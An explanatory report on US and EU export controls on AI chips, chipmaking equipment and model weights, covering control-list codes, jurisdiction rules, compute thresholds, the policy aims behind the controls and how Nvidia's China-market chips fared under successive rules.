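# US and EU export controls on AI chips, chipmaking tools and software: rules, reasons and results

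## What is a dual-use export control, and which parts of AI can it reach?

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Many cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. A machine tool can cut car parts or missile parts, and a processor that trains a translation model can also train one that finds warships in satellite images. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips (processors built for the large parallel calculations behind AI models), the machines that make them, and some related software and services. The European Union controls many of the same goods through a general law on dual-use exports, which does not name a target country.

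Dual-use items include software and technology as well as goods, according to the European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*, part of a review of the EU law that opened in July 2026. "Technology" here means information, such as blueprints, process recipes, manuals and an engineer's advice. The EU law also covers cyber-surveillance tools, because governments can use them for repression. The US and the EU both require a license for some sales rather than banning the trade outright, and most of the law consists of rules about who needs one.

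### Lists, codes and licenses

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for dual-use exports. Its authority comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), center on a control list on which every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Other entries replace the A with B for production tools, D for software or E for technology. For example, 3B001 covers a class of chipmaking machines, and 3E001 covers the know-how for making listed electronics. Computers that contain AI chips fall under 4A090. Anything within US jurisdiction that has no entry gets the label EAR99, and exporters can ship most such goods to most places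 without a license.

An item that is "subject to the EAR" falls under BIS's jurisdiction, but a given sale of it may not need a license. BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the reach of the EAR, puts three large groups under US jurisdiction: everything physically in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is now, and certain foreign-made goods with a link to US parts or technology. Many items in all three groups move without a license every day.

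Whether a sale needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The code settles what the item is, and for many items the code and the destination together decide the matter. AI chips above certain performance thresholds need a license for China, for example. Since November 19, 2026 they also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, meaning that goods end up with a buyer or in a place the license or the law does not allow. That change came in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that matters throughout what follows. (Its text speaks of "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term.)

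A control on the user applies to a company wherever it operates. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a license to supply advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is, even if the chips go to a subsidiary in a country for which no license is otherwise needed. After later rule changes, some exporters doubted that this still held, but BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on May 31 that it did. The same rule applies to Macau and to the other countries in "Country Group D:5", the group of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China.

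A control on use depends on what the item will be used for. BIS requires a license for a wide range of items, some of them ordinary, if the seller knows that they will go into a supercomputer in China. "Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller is not protected by avoiding an obvious question. These controls leave much of the work to the exporter, who has to find out what the customer is doing.

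The best-known control on users is the Entity List, a register of organizations to which exporters may not send listed items, or in many cases any item subject to the EAR, without a license. As of early December 2026, its weak point is that it does not cover a listed company's subsidiary merely because of who owns it. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organizations, but it suspended the change that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until January 10, 2027.

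An exporter's odds of getting a required license depend on the review policy that BIS attaches to the requirement. Under a presumption of denial, the agency refuses unless the applicant shows an exceptional reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its merits. The review policy can matter more than the license requirement itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January, which opened a path to sales without removing any items from the control list.

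Much of the US list and most of the EU's come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996. Its 42 member states, among them the United States, Japan, South Korea, Russia and nearly all EU countries, agree on common lists of dual-use goods and arms. China is not a member. The arrangement issues no licenses and cannot punish anyone. Each member writes the agreed entries into its own law and decides which sales to allow. Changes need consensus, so one member can block a new entry, and Russia's membership has made this a practical problem since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Governments that want to control something new therefore often act alone or in small groups. Japan added advanced chipmaking equipment, including a leading type of lithography machine, to its national list in July 2023. According to BIS, the Netherlands had done the same by September 2024.

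### What AI needs, and what a border can stop

Building an AI model takes chips, fast memory to feed them, data, algorithms and skilled people. The result is a file of learned numbers, called the model's weights. Export controls can restrict some of the inputs much more effectively than others.

Chips are the part of AI best suited to export controls. They are physical objects that someone has to ship, only a few companies can make them, and a large AI project needs thousands of them, along with enough power and cooling to run them. They also become outdated, so a buyer who obtained a good batch three years ago needs another to keep up. Chips can still be smuggled, since a single one is small and worth tens of thousands of dollars, but these features give governments a way to keep count of them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor, shares most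 of these features, and BIS added certain kinds of it to the controls in December 2024.

Export controls cover algorithms and data less fully, partly by design, because US law exempts published information. BIS counts software or technology as published once anyone can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, for example from a public website. The exemption also covers results of basic and applied research that the researchers intend to publish. A scientific paper that describes a better way to train models is therefore outside the EAR once it is published, and so, in general, is a dataset that anyone can download. Training code that a company keeps secret falls under US jurisdiction, though the company may still need no license to send it to most places. Someone who knows a secret method can also take it elsewhere in memory, and the controls restrict what people do only in limited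 cases. For instance, US citizens and residents need permission to support certain weapons programs or foreign military intelligence.

Model weights are awkward to control because they are valuable and hard to produce, yet anyone holding the file can copy it in minutes. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced models, as well as to export chips worldwide, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. BIS never enforced it. The November 2026 rule removed the classification code for weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

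So the controls concentrate on compute, the processing capacity that chips supply. Compute has two main uses, and they place different demands on hardware.

Training sets a model's weights. The system processes a vast amount of text or other data in batches, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to reduce errors. A common approximation is that training a standard language model with *N* weights on *D* tokens (pieces of words) takes 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations. With 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, that comes to 6 × 10²⁴. If each chip can do 1,000 trillion operations per second and spends 40% of its capacity on useful work, a fairly typical share, 10,000 chips would finish in about 17 days, while a single chip would need nearly 500 years. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so they need fast links and usually sit in one place or in a few closely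 connected ones. Leading models take well over ten times as much computation as this example.

Running a finished model, or inference, takes only about 2 × *N* operations per token, or 200 billion here. One chip can do enough arithmetic for 5,000 tokens a second, but reading from memory slows it down. Stored at 16 bits each, the weights fill 200 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of them to produce the next token. If it reads 4 terabytes a second, it manages about 20 tokens a second for a single user. Operators get around this by serving many users at once, so that one pass through the weights yields a token for each of them. This is why HBM matters so much, and why a chip with modest arithmetic speed and very good memory can still be useful for running models.

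Training is easier to detect than inference because it needs many linked chips for weeks. Inference can run on small groups of chips in many places, but serving many users or running agents for hours also takes a lot of hardware. BIS cites both training and inference as reasons for its November 2026 rule, which is meant to limit computing power on a scale that can train or run advanced models with military or intelligence uses.

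### How an AI chip comes into being

Most of the leading AI chips are designed in California by companies such as Nvidia and AMD, which do not make the chips themselves. Their engineers use design software that comes mainly from two other Californian firms, Synopsys and Cadence. The finished design is a set of files, which they send to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. For the most advanced designs, the foundry is usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

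The foundry builds the circuits on a silicon wafer in layers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, other machines etch material away or deposit it, and inspection tools look for defects. This cycle repeats dozens of times over several months. ASML, a Dutch company, leads in lithography and is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Tokyo Electron in Japan dominates the machines that apply and develop the coating. Three US companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are strong in deposition, etching and inspection. No country makes all the tools needed for the most advanced chips, and an advanced factory buys from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

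After fabrication, the wafer is cut into chips, and packaging joins the processor to its HBM on a common base. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States. Packaging has become a separate bottleneck, and TSMC does much of it for AI chips. Server makers then mount the packaged chips on boards, commonly eight to a machine, and data centers link the machines into clusters.

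Each of these steps gives some government control over part of the supply chain, and that control is strongest where there are the fewest suppliers. The United States has the widest reach because its design software and tools are used almost everywhere advanced chips are made, including in factories over which it has no other authority. Two rules give it jurisdiction over foreign-made products on this basis: the foreign direct product rule, which applies based on how a product was made, and the de minimis rule, which applies based on what it contains.

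### One chip, from California to a user in China

A California company might design a chip that a Taiwanese foundry makes, a Malaysian data center installs in a server, and a company in Shanghai uses over the internet. If the chip performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, it would be fast enough to come under 3A090.

**California.** The design files are in the United States, so they are subject to the EAR, and sending them to Taiwan is an export. The AI-chip rules do not require a license for exports to Taiwan, but sending the same files to a foundry in China would require one.

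**Taiwan.** A foreign company makes the chip at its factory in Taiwan. Because the chip is neither in the United States nor made there, US law would not restrict where the foundry could ship it without a special rule. The foreign direct product rule can extend US controls to such chips. BIS applies several versions of the rule for different goods and buyers, and the one for advanced computing has two conditions.

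The first condition is that the product must be on the list of advanced computing items and have one of two links to specified US technology or software. It can be the "direct product" of that technology or software, as when engineers design a chip with controlled US tools. Or it can come from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, which may be testing equipment, is itself the product of such US technology. One essential American etching or inspection machine in the factory is therefore enough to create this link, however little it adds to the chip's value. The second condition concerns destination, and this version of the rule covers every location in the world. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept this worldwide scope.

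The Taiwanese chip meets both conditions, so the foundry needs to check US license requirements before it ships. The foundry also has due diligence duties concerning its customers. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out procedures under which foundries and packaging companies presume that an advanced logic chip is an AI chip for data centers unless there are accepted grounds to conclude otherwise. The presumption doesn't affect the chip in this example, which is a data center AI chip, but it matters when a little-known customer describes a design as a phone processor. In November 2026 BIS reduced the number of ways to overcome the presumption for chip designers from certain countries, including China.

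Until November 19, 2026, a Malaysian-owned data center company in Malaysia could receive the chips without a license, but the local subsidiary of a Chinese company could not. Both now need one. A buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States does not, provided that the exporter reports the shipment. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reported that neighboring Singapore was still assessing what the rule would mean for its data centers.

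Suppose the Malaysian company now wants to sell the assembled server on. The de minimis rule usually applies at this point. Under this rule, a foreign-made product is subject to the EAR if controlled US-origin parts make up more than a set share of its value. The limit is 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a short list that includes Iran and North Korea.

Under BIS's instructions for the calculation, a US part counts as "controlled" in that fraction only if it would need a license to go to the same destination by itself. Suppose the server costs $300,000 and contains eight chips worth $30,000 each, all made in Arizona. Its controlled US content is 80% if it is going to China but zero if it is going to an ordinary German buyer, because the chips would need no license for Germany.

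The result is different if the chips are made in Taiwan. The fraction counts only parts of US origin, and a chip made in Taiwan is a foreign-made part even if it was designed in California. Control over this server therefore has to come from the foreign direct product rule, which covers the chip and also covers listed AI servers if their production has the required link to US technology. Shipping the server from Malaysia to China is a reexport under the EAR and needs a license from BIS, even though neither the seller nor the buyer is American.

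BIS has set the de minimis limit at zero for some goods. Certain advanced chipmaking machines bound for China come under US jurisdiction if they contain even one controlled US-origin chip, unless an exclusion applies. The limit is also zero for one class of lithography equipment used to make advanced chips, but only if the country that first exports the machine does not control its export. This zero limit therefore does not apply to machines first exported from Japan or the Netherlands if that country has put the equipment on its own control list.

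**China.** The company in Shanghai rents time on the Malaysian server, sends its data and code over the network and gets the results back. Because no controlled item enters China, rules written about shipments largely didn't cover this arrangement for years. BIS (2026) said it introduced its new rule because companies could get around the limits on hardware by using it remotely in a third country.

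The November rule regulates the chips in Malaysia by controlling their use, and does not treat the Shanghai company's remote session as an export. A supplier needs a license to send the chips if it knows that the data center will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS reviews these applications case by case. If the data center takes on such a customer after delivery, its owner or operator must get a license then. According to Morrison Foerster, suppliers cannot rely on the de minimis rule once they know of the prohibited use.

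BIS sets the threshold for "significant" in total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. The chip in this example performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 16,000. The license requirement begins above a combined 12,000,000 TPP, equal to 750 of these chips, in one data center or in several linked ones. At the same 40% rate of useful work, 750 chips would need about 230 days to train the 100-billion-weight model described earlier. A Shanghai company that rents 100 chips from a data center with no other Chinese customers stays well below the threshold.

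## Why do the United States and the EU restrict these exports?

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reasons for the controls introduced on October 7, 2022 in the preamble to the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to modernize its armed forces. According to BIS, they helped to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and made military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate. BIS also cited autonomous systems for radar, jamming and intercepting signals, and AI tools that the Chinese state uses to monitor its own citizens.

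The concrete cases in the preamble mostly concern supercomputers and nuclear weapons. BIS cited 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List. In 2015, it had linked four of them to supercomputers believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities. It also quoted a 2021 US intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. BIS asserted military use of AI without naming examples.

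In response to those concerns, BIS required a license for every sale of the listed chips to China, whoever the buyer was, and reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. Its reason for going much further than a ban on sales to the Chinese military was military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's policy of removing the barriers that separate civilian research and business from the armed forces and defense industry. Many older US controls applied only when a seller knew that an item would serve a forbidden purpose. If a university or a cloud company can pass chips, or the results of computing on them, to the military, the seller has no good way of knowing, and the buyer's written promise offers little assurance.

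This reasoning does not by itself limit which exports to restrict. Armies also use trucks, office software and ordinary processors, and military-civil fusion applies to all of them. Governments therefore have to judge which items matter enough to justify the lost trade.

Three weeks before the rule, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale" in some key technologies and been content to stay a couple of generations ahead. He said this was no longer enough for advanced logic and memory chips, where the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

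On a sliding scale, the performance limit rises as American chips improve, so the rival keeps getting better hardware but stays behind. If the limit stays fixed, the gap widens every year. *Back to the Future*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, calls this approach "freeze-in-place". Sullivan also concluded from that year's sanctions on Russia that export controls could hurt an adversary and wear down its strength on the battlefield, as well as prevent harm. These aims are much broader than the military uses listed in the October rule.

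In January 2026, under President Trump, BIS also cited national security when it loosened the controls to allow licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. It wrote that the change was necessary to obtain the security benefits of US leadership in AI. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". BIS kept its bar on military buyers, but it said the new conditions were meant to ensure that China's advanced computing would not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States. Any US lead, however small, would meet that goal, so it is far weaker than Sullivan's.

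### Europe's reasons

The EU's stated reasons overlap with the American ones on military use but differ on almost everything else. The European Commission's *European Economic Security Strategy* (2023) aims to prevent sensitive technologies from leaking to "destinations of concern that operate civil-military fusion strategies". That passage names no country, but "civil-military fusion" is nearly the American label for Chinese policy. The Commission worries that quantum technology, advanced semiconductors or AI could strengthen the military and intelligence services of states that threaten peace.

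Technology leakage is one of four risks in the strategy, along with fragile supply chains, attacks on infrastructure and economic coercion. The Commission was mainly concerned about Europe's own exposure after its recent experience with Russian gas and pandemic shortages. It wanted to keep and extend Europe's technological edge, but it committed to measures that were proportionate to the risk and clearly defined the goods or sectors affected. In October 2023 it listed ten critical technology areas, chosen partly because they could advance military capabilities, DIGITIMES reported. AI and advanced semiconductors were among those it considered especially sensitive. The list was a basis for assessing risks and did not itself restrict any exports.

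The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) gave the traditional purpose of dual-use controls, which is to keep goods from being used in wars, human rights abuses or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The Commission treated the US rules of October 2022 as one example of a growing trend toward unilateral controls. It warned that such controls, even when national security justifies them, can hamper European exporters if they cover commercially available technology outside the internationally agreed lists. It wanted the EU's controls to be based on a European assessment of risks and interests.

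This purpose is narrower than Sullivan's, and it still seemed to describe European policy in late 2026. Reiners (2026) observed in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that Europe was taking a harder line on China over trade, but that its policy remained defensive. European governments did not share Washington's interest in undermining Chinese AI. Reiners added that the EU benefits when Chinese models compete with US companies' closed models.

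### Four different aims

The controls have at least four aims, though officials and lobbyists often speak of them as a single aim, "national security." A given sale can serve one of these aims while damaging another.

**Denying specific military uses** has the widest support. It is the formal reason for the 2022 rule and the part of the US case that the EU shares. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said she had not met a single American who wanted China's military to use US AI technology against the United States, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). A policy with only this aim would succeed if China's military got none of the restricted technology, even if civilian AI in China flourished.

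Sullivan's speech implied the aim of **slowing China's whole AI sector**, which many in Congress hold openly. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman at the same hearing, spoke of a race that will have a winner. In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a committee on competition with China's ruling party, urged the Commerce Department to limit China's total computing power to 10% of that of the United States. Some AI companies also favor tight limits. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). In 2022 BIS stated a narrower aim, limiting Chinese AI for uses contrary to US interests. But a control that applies to every Chinese buyer slows the whole sector, even if nobody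 intends it to.

**Limiting the spread of dangerous AI capabilities** is a separate aim. It concerns what a model would let its user do, such as build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, whether that user is a terrorist group or a government anywhere. BIS came closest to this aim in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it justified partly by such risks. BIS never enforced that rule, so this aim plays little part in the current controls.

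**Protecting industry** is the aim governments are least willing to put first. Trade law gives them much more room to restrict exports for security than for commercial advantage, and China took the 2022 controls to the World Trade Organization in December 2022. Still, one condition of the January 2026 rule is that sales to China must not delay orders from American customers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions* had asked for similar priority on the ground that every H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, used scarce parts and factory capacity that could have gone to US developers. The EU lists competitiveness among its strategy's priorities.

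Chinese critics see the industrial aim as the real one. In *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, experts accused US officials of stretching the meaning of national security. But the controls are an odd way to protect American chipmakers, because they reduce those companies' sales. US AI developers have more to gain, because the controls leave their Chinese competitors short of hardware.

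Suppose a Chinese online retailer buys 10,000 H200 chips and never lets the military use them. The sale would not concern someone who cares only about military use, but it would be a setback for someone who wants to slow Chinese AI. Nvidia would make money. If the retailer used the chips to train a model and published the weights, anyone could download the model, along with any dangerous abilities it has.

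### The comparison with nuclear controls and CoCom

The case for using chip controls to contain dangerous AI follows the same logic as nuclear nonproliferation, which is to find an ingredient the weapon needs and persuade everyone who can supply it to withhold it. Governments have run two large systems that are useful for comparison.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its 48 members, which include the United States, Russia and China, agree on conditions for selling nuclear materials and equipment. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc and, under rules that loosened over time, from China.

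Nuclear controls target a scarce input. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large, costly plants that few countries have. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one weapon. AI chips are also a fairly good target for controls because so few companies can make them. A few stolen kilograms of plutonium are an emergency, but a few hundred smuggled chips barely matter to a project that needs tens of thousands. Chip controls can therefore tolerate more leaks than nuclear ones, at least for the largest projects. However, the amount of computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls as methods improve, whereas physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb. CoCom had no single scarce input to control. Its lists ran from machine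 tools to telephone exchanges, and in 1976 a Pentagon advisory panel under Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments argued that the West should worry less about products and more about the know-how to make them.

A control also needs a recognizable threshold. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, most power reactors use fuel of 3% to 5%, and weapons typically use about 90%. Uranium officially counts as "highly enriched" at 20%, and inspectors can measure whether a sample is above or below that level. There is no comparable dividing line for chip speed. When BIS set the upper limit for its new review policy in January 2026, it cited two commercial products, the H200 and AMD's MI325X, as examples of chips below the limit. CoCom similarly had to keep raising its speed limits for computers because ordinary commercial machines kept exceeding them. A limit on the combined power of a data center, like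 the one BIS introduced in November 2026, is more relevant to training a large model, but it still measures the hardware rather than how dangerous the resulting model is.

AI's civilian uses are especially hard to separate from its military ones. Reactor fuel cannot explode like a bomb, so a country can have nuclear power without having bomb material, and inspectors can check that it stays that way. That separation is imperfect, because the same centrifuges can make both fuel and bomb material, and enriching uranium to 5% takes well over half the work needed to reach weapons grade. With AI, however, the same chips, and sometimes the same model, can sort parcels or pick targets, and an inspector who counts the chips in a building learns little about what they compute. CoCom had the same problem with machine tools. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled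 milling machines that, according to US officials, helped its navy make quieter submarine propellers. BIS's argument about military-civil fusion also depends on the assumption that nobody can reliably separate civilian from military use in China.

The nuclear and chip controls also differ in how far suppliers agree. The established nuclear powers, including rivals, share an interest in keeping other countries from becoming nuclear powers. The United States imposed the 2022 chip controls unilaterally, and BIS wrote that it would replace them with multilateral controls if an international regime adopted any. Adoption looks unlikely while Russia can block new entries in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Japanese and Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment resemble CoCom more than the Nuclear Suppliers Group, because they involve allies acting against a rival outside their group that is trying to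 become a supplier itself.

Chips are therefore like nuclear material in being hard to make, but otherwise more like the goods that CoCom controlled. This is a strong reason to doubt that export controls alone could keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands permanently, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they could slow China down. CoCom's members did not expect to deny the Soviet Union computers forever, and Soviet computing did trail by years, although it is hard to say how much of the lag came from the embargo rather than from central planning.

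### What a delay is worth

Defenders of the controls can accept most of this and reply that the controls don't have to deny a rival all chips to work. A rival with fewer and worse chips trains its best models later, runs fewer copies of them and has less computing power left for experiments. Secretary of State Marco Rubio took this view when he defended controls on chipmaking equipment before the Senate in June 2026. He said the US lead "is not irreversible, it has to be sustained", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

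By a rough calculation, the House committee's 10% limit might delay China by about two to three years, depending on how fast computing power grows. Suppose the computing power behind each side's largest models grows by a factor of *g* every year, and China always has a tenth as much as the United States. China then reaches any given scale log 10 / log *g* years later, which is about 1.7 years if *g* is 4 and 3.3 years if growth slows to a doubling each year. The real delay would be shorter if Chinese developers used their chips more efficiently or learned from published American methods, and longer if they had to spread their chips over more projects.

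The value of a 1.7-year lead depends on what happens during that time. Senator Scott expects the race to have a winner, so for him even a short lead could be decisive. If the race has no end, a steady delay is still useful to a military planner, just as it helps to face an opponent with older aircraft. For dangerous capabilities available to anyone, a delay gives governments time to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software or screening orders for synthetic DNA, but its value depends on whether they do so. All these benefits also depend on the controls not speeding up China's own chipmaking so much that the lead later shrinks.

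### The argument for keeping China dependent

Supporters of chip sales to China think this last assumption is wrong. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has argued for years that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei a protected home market, where they can earn the money and gain the experience to compete abroad. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology, and that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. Huang has an obvious stake in these sales, since he has put the Chinese market at $50 billion.

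Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025, as the administration prepared to let H20 sales resume, that the aim was to sell China enough that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", as Rabello reported in *Lutnick* (2025). In the same interview, which Quartz covered more fully, Lutnick said that China could build its own chips, so the United States should stay one step ahead of those and keep the Chinese buying. This is the sliding scale that Sullivan discarded, except that the reference point is China's products instead of America's.

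Customers come to depend on Nvidia mainly through its software. Developers write programs for Nvidia chips with its CUDA tools, and moving the work to another company's chips takes time and specialist skill. As Just Security describes the argument, the more a company builds on CUDA, the more likely it is that its next AI spending will also go to American companies.

Selling chips to China can keep it dependent on US technology only if switching stays expensive. *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that sales are unlikely to create lasting dependence. The largest customers might be able to switch because a company that spends billions on chips can afford engineers to adapt its most important programs, though a small laboratory probably can't.

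Beijing also has to allow China to depend on American chips. China told its technology companies to halt H20 orders after Lutnick's remark, which its leaders found insulting, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*. By then, China had been trying for years to move away from foreign chips. The American bans probably made this effort more urgent, as Huang's supporters can argue, but renewed sales would not necessarily undo it, since a government that has been cut off once has good reason to expect it again.

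ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a discussion of the H20 decision, asks how dependent on US chips China would let itself become and whether the United States could use that dependence later. Just Security likens AI chips to generators rather than to power companies. A generator keeps running after its maker stops selling to its owner, so a threat to cut off chip sales would take effect only gradually, as the chips aged and the buyer needed more. Renting gives the supplier more leverage, because a data center can end a customer's access in a day. The dependence argument therefore fits poorly with BIS's decisions to allow case-by-case chip sales in January 2026 and then restrict large-scale renting abroad in November.

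The hardest requirement is that the chips be good enough for Chinese companies to prefer them to Huawei's, but not so good that they add much to what China could do without them. In July 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected that officials were comparing the H20 with better American chips, when they should have compared it with what Chinese factories could supply in quantity. The committee argued that the H20 was far ahead of those Chinese chips and would substantially help Chinese AI.

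The committee's August proposal still aimed to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. It would have allowed sales of chips slightly better than the best that China could make at scale, with the 10% limit on total computing power to reduce the harm from those sales. To run this scheme, BIS would need reliable estimates of how many chips Huawei makes and how good they are, and a count of every advanced chip in China, including smuggled ones.

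## Which AI chips may be sold to China under US rules?

As of December 9, 2026, US companies can sell Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips on the control list to buyers in China if BIS grants a license, which it considers case by case. BIS presumes denial for anything more powerful, including Nvidia's B200, part of its newer Blackwell generation. But few H200s have reached mainland China, largely because the Chinese government limits their import.

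Twice between 2022 and early 2025, BIS set a limit, Nvidia designed a chip just below it, and BIS then changed the rules to restrict that chip. Since the summer of 2025, BIS has mostly loosened the rules.

### The 2022 test and the A800

The October 2022 rule created entry 3A090, which covers AI chips. A chip needed a license for China only if it met two thresholds. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processed, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia's A100, then the standard AI chip, met both, at 4,992 and 600 GB/s.

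The rule restricted only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia needed to get below just one of them. It kept the A100's processor, cut the speed of its links to other chips to 400 GB/s, and began selling it in China as the A800 in November 2022. In 2023 it did the same with the faster H100, which became the H800. A single H800 did AI arithmetic as fast as a single H100. The slower links were a disadvantage when thousands of chips trained a model together, but engineers can reduce this disadvantage by having the chips exchange less data or compute while data is in transit.

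### TPP and performance density

In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. The new test used two measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Each step is a multiplication followed by an addition, which chipmakers count as two operations in their datasheets, so TPP is the datasheet speed times the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result. Makers often advertise a doubled speed for "sparse" data, in which half the numbers are zero, but BIS uses the ordinary speed. The applicable die area is the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic circuits made with modern three-dimensional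 transistors.

A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any row of this table:

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The 2023 rule let exporters use a license exception for chips in the lower tier, 3A090.b, if they notified BIS in advance and BIS did not object. Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. This exempted most gaming cards but not Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,285, so Nvidia made a slower version for China.

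Without the density measure, a company could avoid the TPP limit by selling the same computing power in smaller chips. A quarter-size H100 would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 limit, and a buyer could link four of them to recover much of the original's computing power. But each small chip would be as dense as the full H100, so 3A090.a would still cover it. A designer can lower the density only by using more silicon for the same amount of computing, which makes the chip more expensive to produce.

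The next table applies the formulas to figures from the makers' datasheets. The A100, for example, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its die measures 826 square millimeters, which gives a density of 6.0. The densities of the MI325X and B200 are estimates based on approximate die areas.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
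|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 |
| MI325X | 1,307.4 | 20,918 | about 9 | 6,000 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 22 | 8,000 |

### The H20 and the 15% payment

Nvidia designed the H20 to pass the 2023 test. It used the H100's large die but disabled most of the computing power, which lowered both total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. Chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 are on the list if their density reaches 3.2, so the H20 is just below the limit. At a TPP of 2,400 the density limit falls to 1.6, which would have put the H20 on the list.

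This was a severe handicap for training. The training run described in the first section, of a model with 100 billion weights, would take about 18 days on 10,000 H200s and about 117 days on 10,000 H20s. But neither TPP nor density measures memory speed, which often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. The H20 reads from memory about a fifth faster than the H100, so it could produce text faster for a single user, even though the H100 has almost seven times its TPP.

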